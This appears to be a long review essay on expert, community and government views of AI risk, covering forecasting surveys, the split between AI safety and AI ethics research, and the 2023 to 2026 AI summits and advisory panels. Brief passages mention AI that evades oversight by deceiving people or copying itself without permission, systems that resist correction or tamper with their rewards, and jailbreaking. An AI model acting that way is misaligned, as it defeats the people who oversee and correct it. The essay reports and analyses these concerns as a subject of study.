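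The evaluative category used by Koçak and colleagues also mixes moral judgements with judgements about evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected that claims of AI catastrophe offer no testable hypotheses. When the models gave his clash with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky an irregular label, Koçak and colleagues classed it as evaluative. They acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. The second kind seems to matter a great deal, since the two sides in the collaboration differed over how far to trust theory.

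The supplement compares professional groups only across all AI topics combined, so its results may not hold for extinction in particular. The odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than optimistic were about 2.2 times as high for academics as for industry leaders, and about 2.8 times as high after adjusting for topic. Creative and media guests were even more pessimistic than academics. The comparison is by sector rather than discipline, so philosophers and computer scientists are grouped together as academics.

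### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose economists and computer scientists disagreed modestly about growth, provides a more recent view. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's introduction to it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts.

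Superforecasters' views on the pace of AI have moved close to those of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A larger share of superforecasters than experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years (69.8% against 57.5%).

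The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters are not complacent about AI in general, and they were slightly more worried than the experts about harm on this scale, which is smaller than extinction.

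For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the institute published the experts' medians under the slow and rapid scenarios from its economic survey:

| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' long-run estimates were five times as high assuming rapid progress as assuming slow progress. That difference is not far short of the eightfold gap between specialists and superforecasters in the tournament, although this outcome is much less extreme than extinction. Some experts thought smaller disasters would serve as warnings and prompt protective action before so many people died.

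The institute's summaries of these two surveys give no separate results for computer scientists and economists. They also give no extinction estimates, so it is too early to conclude that the old gap has closed. A rough calculation suggests it may have narrowed. Suppose a superforecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2070, broadly in line with the panel's medians, and keeps the tournament's estimate of about 1.5% for extinction if AGI arrives by then. The overall risk is then about 1%, up from 0.38% but still a third of the specialists' figure.

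### Field, reference class or selection

Field of training has the least support as an explanation. The institute grouped people by expertise, forecasting record or opinion, and Koçak and colleagues grouped them by type of job, so neither can isolate the effect of what someone studied. Two of the sceptics in the collaboration were domain experts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Language models drafted most of that review, and the observation is general, but it is consistent with surveys of AI researchers.

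Selection into AI-risk work clearly affects these estimates. People in a movement worried about AI had recommended the concerned participants in the collaboration, so selection is the best explanation for their estimates of 20% to 25%. It explains the specialists' 3% in the tournament less well, because the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed gave medians of 5% and 10%, though for a broader outcome than extinction. It is therefore hard to attribute the specialists' concern to effective altruism alone.

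Differences in reference class, the set of past cases to which people compare AI, explain more of the remaining disagreement. They explain how two groups could agree that very capable AI is coming this century and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. They also explain why new facts about AI's abilities changed people's views so little, because someone who expects the world to absorb each new technology can accept a surprising test result without expecting disaster.

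How each group was selected may affect which past cases its members compare AI with. Superforecasters earned their title on short-run questions, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy, so people who kept expecting upheaval would mostly have failed to qualify. AI-risk work presumably attracts people who already find the comparison with extinct species convincing. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the comparison itself, researchers could recruit AI specialists at random, record their degrees and their ties to effective altruism, and ask which past cases they had in mind before asking for a probability.

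## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research communities

Two research communities study harm from AI. Researchers in AI safety mostly ask how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control, and many of them worry about extinction. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. The ties to effective altruism that made it hard to compare AI specialists with superforecasters are concentrated in AI safety.

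AI safety and AI ethics both draw on philosophy and computer science, so the divide between the two communities is not a divide between disciplines. Nick Bostrom, who helped found the study of AI safety, is a philosopher. Timnit Gebru, one of the safety community's best-known critics, is a computer scientist, as are many of the people she criticises. The studies below group people by what they publish, which circles they belong to or what they claim to know about, and none compares people by the subject of their degrees.

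### Two accounts of what goes wrong

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more capable than people could destroy humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such concerns into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their goals, supervision of work that people struggle to check, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers focus on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that organisations already use.

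Suppose a company trains software to pick job applicants who resemble its past successful employees, and the software rejects most women. Safety and ethics researchers could explain this differently and both be right. A safety researcher would probably say that the company gave the system the wrong objective, and would worry about a far more capable system with the same fault. An ethics researcher would be more likely to say that the software repeated the company's history of discrimination, and would ask who chose the objective and what the rejected women can do about it.

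Safety and ethics researchers use different methods. Safety researchers attack a system to find dangerous failures, or study its internal workings. Ethics researchers audit systems for bias, involve affected people in design, and work out who should be legally responsible for harm. Some of this work overlaps because both groups want to understand opaque models and have people supervise them reliably.

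AI ethics has two well-established conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and one on AI, ethics and society. Safety researchers have a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and many also publish on web forums. However, only about 23% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller analysed came from these three conferences. The rest came from general conferences on AI and language processing, where both communities present their work.

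### Forums, forecasts and donors

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities, which it says reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It illustrates this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce risk, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening.

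Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism, funded the adversarial collaboration on forecasting AI risk and helped choose the participants who were concerned about that risk. A donor that already considers AI dangerous may therefore have influenced the evidence about how dangerous it is. But Open Philanthropy also paid for the sceptics' time, and the published results gave both sides' probabilities.

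Ahmed and colleagues also describe how donations spread the community's ideas. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund, which supported many organisations and projects concerned with the long-term future. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community continued to grow.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so their study can't show that the safety community is unusual. Ethics researchers also share values, favour certain venues and teach students. *First Monday* published the study in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. An issue with that aim was likely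 to attract critical papers, though this does not make the criticism wrong.

A community's history is also weak evidence of whether its claims are true. Effective altruists spread the worry that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, but they did not invent it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay that draws on Ahmed and colleagues, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960.

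More recent reporting supports the claim that the safety community is close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A small circle of similar donors funds much of the training for new researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain from criticising this arrangement. Roytburg and Miller mention that the two communities have separate funding sources but do not trace those of the ethics community.

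Safety researchers gave the publication Transformer practical reasons for working outside universities and journals. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on whether AI systems follow human values, and university laboratories cannot afford the computing power that the most capable models need. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Transformer adds that overworked academics increasingly leave peer review to ChatGPT.

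These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't explain why researchers would avoid outside criticism after publishing. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not using traditional venues. One, which is close to what the critics allege, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers from the safety community sometimes rediscover existing methods, which is a predictable result of talking mainly to colleagues.

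### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms and 9.5% matched both.

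In a co-authorship network of 4,564 people, which left out anyone with only one paper, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 51%.

That comparison overstates the separation because its method is partly circular. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, and a joint paper affects the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to receive the same label even if they come from different communities. Someone with only safety papers could never have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to belong to both groups.

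The links between the fields must therefore involve people who had matched terms from both lists, who made up 51% of the authors in the network. The published percentages fit together exactly if each of these people was assigned to one side, but Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they chose the side. A single term was enough to put an author in the mixed group, so the 51% figure does not show that half of the authors belong to both communities.

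A second network avoids the circularity by linking papers that share an author and labeling each paper from its own text. In this network, 71.2% of links joined papers in the same field, compared with about 52% expected by chance. People do tend to stay in one field, but the 83.1% figure overstates this tendency.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. For each pair of authors from different fields, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. They compared the results with what they got after shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random:

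| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1% is about 46 people, so a very small group does hold the two fields together. But the shuffled figures are almost as high, so any two groups in this network would depend heavily on the same prolific authors. In the abstract, the top 5% of papers account for most of the connections, whereas the results refer to authors. Better evidence that these authors matter is that removing the 400 best-connected people raised the share of links within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%.

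The distances between authors are also less extreme than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were within five links of each other, so an ethics author was slightly closer on average to safety authors than to other ethics authors. Safety authors were more tightly connected, with 23.6% of pairs within five links.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and web forums, where much of the safety community publishes. Their list of safety terms was also broad, including "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and "out-of-distribution" (data unlike the training data), so many of the researchers they counted under safety may have no connection with the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The division between that narrower community and AI ethics could well be deeper than the one Roytburg and Miller measured.

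### What safety papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that is corrupted or unusual. The second largest covered the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, including understanding how they reach decisions. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and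 power stations reliable.

The search partly determined this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers who worry about extinction often publish first. Their review describes peer-reviewed safety research well, but the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied does much of its work outside peer-reviewed venues.

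Readers also cannot tell from a concrete topic why a researcher chose it. A researcher may study how to supervise a model's work because today's models make mistakes, or because supervision might one day keep a superintelligent machine under control, and the resulting papers could look almost identical. Relatedly, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe that many technical problems apply to both present and future systems.

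Safety research also remains distinct from ethics research when it studies present problems. The eight groups of risks do not include discrimination, although two of them include privacy. A model that handles corrupted images perfectly can still help the police to watch a minority. The communities therefore differ in the kind of harm they study as well as in how far ahead they look.

The boundary also depends on what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple definition of safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would make nearly all of AI ethics part of AI safety. They argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

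### How 272 experts ranked the risks

If a person's research community determined which risks they feared, experts from different specialisms should rank the risks differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. From September to November 2025 they ran a Delphi study, which polls experts repeatedly and shows them the panel's answers between rounds. The 272 participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They worked in universities, companies, governments and other organisations in 37 countries.

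The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each one they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, assuming that nobody took further steps to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic", the highest level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. These risks came out as the most severe:

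| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 84 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 68 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 71 |

The averages are too close together to rank, but the list includes concerns from both communities. Roytburg and Miller had classified weapons and dangerous capabilities as safety topics, and misinformation and imbalances of power as ethics topics.

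Saeri and colleagues do not break the answers down by field of expertise, and the severity ratings cannot substitute for that comparison. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so a different group judged each one. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, for example. Those who rated it gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it, the same chance as for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may overrate it, so the two 12% figures may reflect who gave the ratings as much as the risks themselves.

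On one question, which avoided this problem, all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. No risk reached a third of the panel, so the experts had not converged on a single priority.

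The experts' rankings also depended on what they were asked. Excessive reliance on AI was their eighth most common concern but ranked twentieth in severity. Some were evidently worried about a harm that the severity scale measured poorly, or that they did not know well enough to rate.

Participants claimed expertise in an average of about eight of the 24 risks, so the panel does not divide neatly into safety and ethics specialists. One hundred of them claimed expertise in discrimination. Anyone could use the study's public data to compare the top concerns of participants who claimed expertise in discrimination but not dangerous capabilities with the top concerns of those who claimed the reverse. Agreement between the two groups might partly reflect the Delphi method, which encourages participants to learn from each other's answers.

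### Whether long-term concerns crowd out present harms

Many ethics researchers accuse the safety community of drawing attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The ethics researchers reason that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters leaves less for harms that fall mainly on marginalised groups, and those groups must in effect wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Gebru made a similar case in Wired, calling the effective altruists' version of AI safety dangerous.

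Some critics add that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that build AI. Transformer describes executives who warn that their models could do terrible harm and argue that a responsible company must build them before an irresponsible one does. If this argument persuades regulators, talk of extinction could protect companies from rules on the harm they do today.

Whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Someone who gives to AI safety because of extinction risk might otherwise support pandemic research rather than research on biased hiring software. Talent is a better example of a resource the two fields share. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and some of those applicants could have studied fairness instead.

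Little evidence suggests that safety has crowded ethics out of research. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at the conferences they studied, and only 3.4% of the AI researchers whom the London team surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. Neither figure shows how much ethics research there would have been without the safety community. An experiment on whether warnings of extinction distract the public cannot show where grants or researchers go.

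Evidence about policy is also mixed. Roytburg and Miller write that the *International AI Safety Report*, a large review for governments, concentrates on control and existential risk and largely neglects bias. Saeri and colleagues describe the report as covering threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Bias could appear in the report and still receive little attention, but "largely neglects" may be too strong.

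Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers may ask for justice or inclusion without specifying what an engineer should change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair where a harm has a technical remedy, but weaker where the appropriate remedy is to change a law or not use the system at all.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the danger. The distraction argument depends on extinction from AI being very unlikely, but at least half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. Calling the subject a distraction is hard to justify at that level of risk, though it may be reasonable for someone who thinks such numbers are guesswork. Critics could also accept a high figure but doubt that today's research will reduce the risk, which would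 still give them a case for putting present harms first.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think equating safety with existential risk hurts the safety community too. It can put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures altogether. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat different groups fairly. Such a test would give the two communities a reason to work together, but a funder with money for only one project would still have to choose between present and future harms.

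## How governments moved between risk and opportunity, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. At the first, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. At the fourth, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". The change is clear from the published texts, but its causes are harder to identify because elections, competition for investment and the release of powerful new AI products happened in the same years. Most of the evidence groups people by country or public office, and only the biographies of official advisers contain much information about discipline.

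### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government named the first meeting, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its aims were to consider the risks of AI, especially from the most advanced systems, and to discuss how countries could reduce them together. The government invited other governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers.

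*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with AI's opportunities. The attending governments then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed some of the danger to problems of control and "alignment with human intent", the vocabulary of AI safety researchers. But they also called for work on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, the usual concerns of AI ethics, and for regulation that supports innovation. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", so it would be an exaggeration to say the summit was about human extinction.

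At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The summit gave benefits more equal weight than Bletchley had, but ministers from 27 countries were also more specific about danger. In a statement that accompanies the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they named two kinds of severe risk: AI that helps non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wanted to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

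The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had a different agenda. The statement from 58 countries (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covers access to AI in poorer countries, open models, jobs, market concentration and energy use. The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about the reliability of information. The governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety but included no thresholds for severe risk. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement (Down To Earth, *AI Summit 2025*, 2025).

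India organised its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, as did China and Russia.

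The table counts every use of "risk", "risks" or "risk-based" in each text. The country totals leave out the EU and other international organisations.

| Text | Countries | Uses of "risk" | Most serious danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 17 | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 4 | None in particular |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 22 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight |
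| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 1 | Unreliable information |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 0 | None in particular |

Counting one word is a crude measure, partly because the texts differ in length. The New Delhi declaration also has a section on secure and trustworthy AI, which covers some of the same topics in different terms but does not describe what might go wrong. Still, the Seoul ministers wrote more about severe risks than governments had at Bletchley, so the concern dropped between Seoul and Paris rather than fading steadily.

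New signatories cannot fully explain the change. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with 64 others. A text that has to suit 90 governments will usually be vaguer than one for 28. But the Bletchley signatories included China and the United States, so rival powers were able to agree on a warning in 2023.

As catastrophe disappeared from these texts, present harms gained some ground in Paris, where the governments wrote about working conditions, gender equality and consumer protection. They did not gain ground in New Delhi, as they should have if the two concerns had been competing for space. The New Delhi declaration mentions none of bias, fairness, privacy or human rights, which all appear in the Bletchley Declaration. By February 2026 the governments' joint text had dropped most of what worried either the safety or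 the ethics community, and dealt mainly with how to spread AI more widely.

The Bletchley declaration was no more binding than those of later summits, since none of them contains penalties or any means of enforcement. The most practical discussion at Bletchley was a smaller session on testing, where leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes this session. China had signed the main declaration but was not one of the ten countries. The most detailed warnings came from the Seoul summit, where the same ten countries signed the leaders' declaration and China signed neither that nor the ministers' statement.

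### The scientists who advise governments

The nations at Bletchley mandated a series of scientific reviews of advanced AI, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the reviews. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The summit thus gave a group of scientists a regular audience among governments, and they kept it after the declarations stopped warning of catastrophe.

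Bengio and colleagues describe the contributors as coming from diverse disciplines. This is hard to verify because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists people by employer, which does not show whether someone at a university is an economist or a computer scientist. The senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, the economist who produced one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. His role shows that someone can expect modest economic gains from AI and still help assess its dangers.

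The United Nations has a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, and the UN's *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each. Sorting them by the main field in those biographies gives this count:

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing, AI or engineering | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
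| Children's rights and digital media | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |

The count is approximate because the biographies describe people's work more often than their degrees. Two of the 32 members in the technical group could arguably belong elsewhere: one runs a company called CoastGIS, and the other is known for connecting technical innovation with policy. Without them, the group would still make up three-quarters of the panel. The economist, Leslie Teo, now leads the development of AI products in Singapore. Sector also matters, because members hold posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank.

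Several of the panel's computer scientists work on responsible AI or AI's effects on society, so the panel will not necessarily ignore social harms even though it is short of social scientists. If a person's field predicts their opinion of AI as weakly as it did in Bao's survey, replacing ten computer scientists with ten economists might change the questions the panel asks and the methods it trusts more than its average view of AI.

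The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. The countries that objected did not complain about the panel's disciplines, and Mexico's representative praised its balance of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives. The geographic balance is the easiest to confirm, as the members come from all five UN regions. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the UN.

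Bengio, a computer scientist, also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel still seems to have looked beyond technical dangers. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports a warning that whether people benefit from AI will depend on governance, investment and international cooperation, a view that governments at any of the four summits could have shared.

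### Extinction warnings and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction argument is true of public opinion. They showed participants apocalyptic warnings about AI and found that the warnings did not reduce concern about present threats. Participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about existential risk.

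Finding no effect is convincing only if the study was large enough to detect one. An experiment with 2,400 people split evenly into two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants, so they would probably have detected a large distraction effect even after dividing people among several messages.

The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* on the forum LessWrong welcomed the study's result but objected to how Emma Hoes announced it. It quoted her as contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", and pointed out that someone who used that phrase was unlikely to have biased the study in favour of people who warn about extinction.

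In a University of Zurich release (2025), Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her participants could worry about both without giving anything up, whereas a minister with time to pass one bill, or the host of a two-day summit, has to choose. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public complacent about present harms, but they cannot show how those warnings affect a government's agenda.

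Warnings of extinction could also fail simply because they don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, and don't connect such stories to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is compatible with the Zurich result, because a warning can leave other worries intact without persuading anyone to write to a politician. However, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages for an advocacy group, and concern in a message test does not show that people would go on to put pressure on a government.

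### What local officials in the United States expect

Politicians may respond to different arguments than the public does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The surveys recorded officials' party and level of education but not what they had studied.

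Most officials surveyed expected that between 2025 and 2050 AI would bring more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and more political polarisation (59%). A majority also expected more innovation (62%) and better transport and infrastructure (51%). Like the largest group of AI scientists in Bao's survey, many of these officials apparently expected both serious harm and substantial benefits.

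The questionnaire's 17 effects did not include extinction, so the survey did not measure how many officials feared it. The closest item was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some concerns in choosing topics. The funder's priorities probably do not explain the omission, because the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, paid for the data collection.

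Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. This 18-point rise is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16, although the difference between their increases was not statistically significant.

It is less clear whether officials' expectations of AI also changed. In their main analysis, which treated "I don't know" as a neutral answer, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in expectations about any of the 17 effects. When they instead estimated what the undecided officials would have answered, they found significantly lower expectations of benefits and higher expectations of harm to the country as a whole. On a separate question about AI's overall effect until 2100, the share of negative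 answers rose from 35% to 55%. Officials therefore probably became more pessimistic, as well as more willing to regulate.

The survey also included a small experiment in which some officials, before answering the question about 2100, read a reminder that children born in their community today might still be alive then. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the reminder may have had no effect. It mentioned no danger, so the experiment tested the effect of encouraging long-term thinking, not of warning about extinction.

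More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Even so, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for people who might lose their jobs to automation, and 58% opposed a universal basic income. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies, much as economists and the public did in Karger and colleagues' survey.

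### Elections, competition, lobbying and events

Elections may explain part of the change between Seoul and Paris. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Both countries had signed the earlier texts but did not sign the Paris statement. Elections explain these refusals better than they explain the statement's content, since 58 other countries agreed to it. France and India did not choose their agendas because of a change of leader, since Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi were already in office when their governments signed at Bletchley.

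The hosts' statements are better evidence for industrial competition. Before the Paris summit, the French president's office circulated a background note (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2025) that called for a European strategy to attract AI development and a coalition of companies to help Europe produce future industry leaders. After the New Delhi summit, India's technology minister called it a "grand success" and said it had brought more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment (NewsX, 2026). Hosts who want investors to sign contracts have an obvious reason to emphasize opportunity over risk.

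The United States also cited competition when it objected to the UN panel. Its representative told the General Assembly that advanced technologies would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel, but both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, dated one week later. The American government was apparently willing to support international statements about AI if they were voluntary and did not add to the UN's authority. That would help explain why so many countries could endorse the New Delhi text, though the United States may have had other reasons for doing so.

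These documents show what governments wanted, but not that anyone removed a warning to get it. The countries at Bletchley also wanted innovation, and said so in the same declaration as their warning. Successive drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts, with a record of who asked for each change, would be much stronger evidence.

The role of lobbying is also unclear. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that companies could easily have suggested, but the declaration does not show who proposed it. Access alone is a poor explanation for the change, because AI companies also had access to leaders at Bletchley, where governments issued their strongest joint warning.

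Events are another possible cause, and the best evidence for this is the survey of local officials, in which support for regulation jumped in the year ChatGPT appeared. Hatz and colleagues note that the number of AI bills in the US Congress also rose, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and that state legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. They cannot rule out other influences in the same period. Warnings about existential risk also became more common in 2023, partly because people had more reason to listen once a capable chatbot existed. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effect of what experts said about it.

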